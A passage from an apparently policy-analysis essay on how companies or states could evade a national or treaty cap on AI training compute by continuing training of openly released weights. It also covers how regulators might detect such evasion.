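| How the regulator learns where the weights came from | inspectors check the starting file | B's own statement, then tests on the finished model |
| Continuer in a country outside the system | visible only to intelligence agencies | probably not visible |
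| What remains possible | small modifications, and large ones that the law permits | large continuations that nobody reports |

No country has a system like the one in the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to it. They thought large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet but might appear as governments took superintelligence more seriously. Governments would also have more chips to find if they waited longer.

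### The most plausible version

If a country adopted a cap backed only by reporting laws, the most likely way past it would be for A to make an ordinary open release and for B, a company with a product to sell, to continue training the model. A and B would not need an agreement. A could publish for the same reasons Moonshot did, and B would save about $183 million in computing costs. Cursor's work on Kimi is already close to this, although Cursor and Moonshot had a commercial partnership and no cap applied to them.

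A planned handover to an affiliate is less plausible, because publishing the weights also lets A's competitors start from them. It becomes more attractive if the law exempts published weights and checks only for formal partners. Continuation by a foreign company or state is plausible whenever the cap is national. It could be the most serious case, because the regulator would have no authority over that company or state. A volunteer project of B's size is unlikely at current prices. If chips were monitored and added training were limited, the main remaining risk would be a state that stayed outside the agreement or cheated on it.

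Evidence of preparation would make a planned handover the better explanation, for example if A released the files needed to resume training and an affiliate had already booked its chips.

If open models began to cluster between 90 and 100 percent of a cap after it took effect, some developers would probably be choosing their stopping point because of the cap. To tell whether they wanted others to continue the training, the regulator would have to check whether open models cluster there more tightly than models whose weights are kept private. Both comparisons would require accurate compute figures from the developers, because outside estimates are too rough.

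Suppose a strong open model stayed available just below a cap for a year, with chips for rent and no rule against continuing its training, and no company added more than a few percent to the model's training compute. That would suggest few companies think the tactic is worth $100 million.
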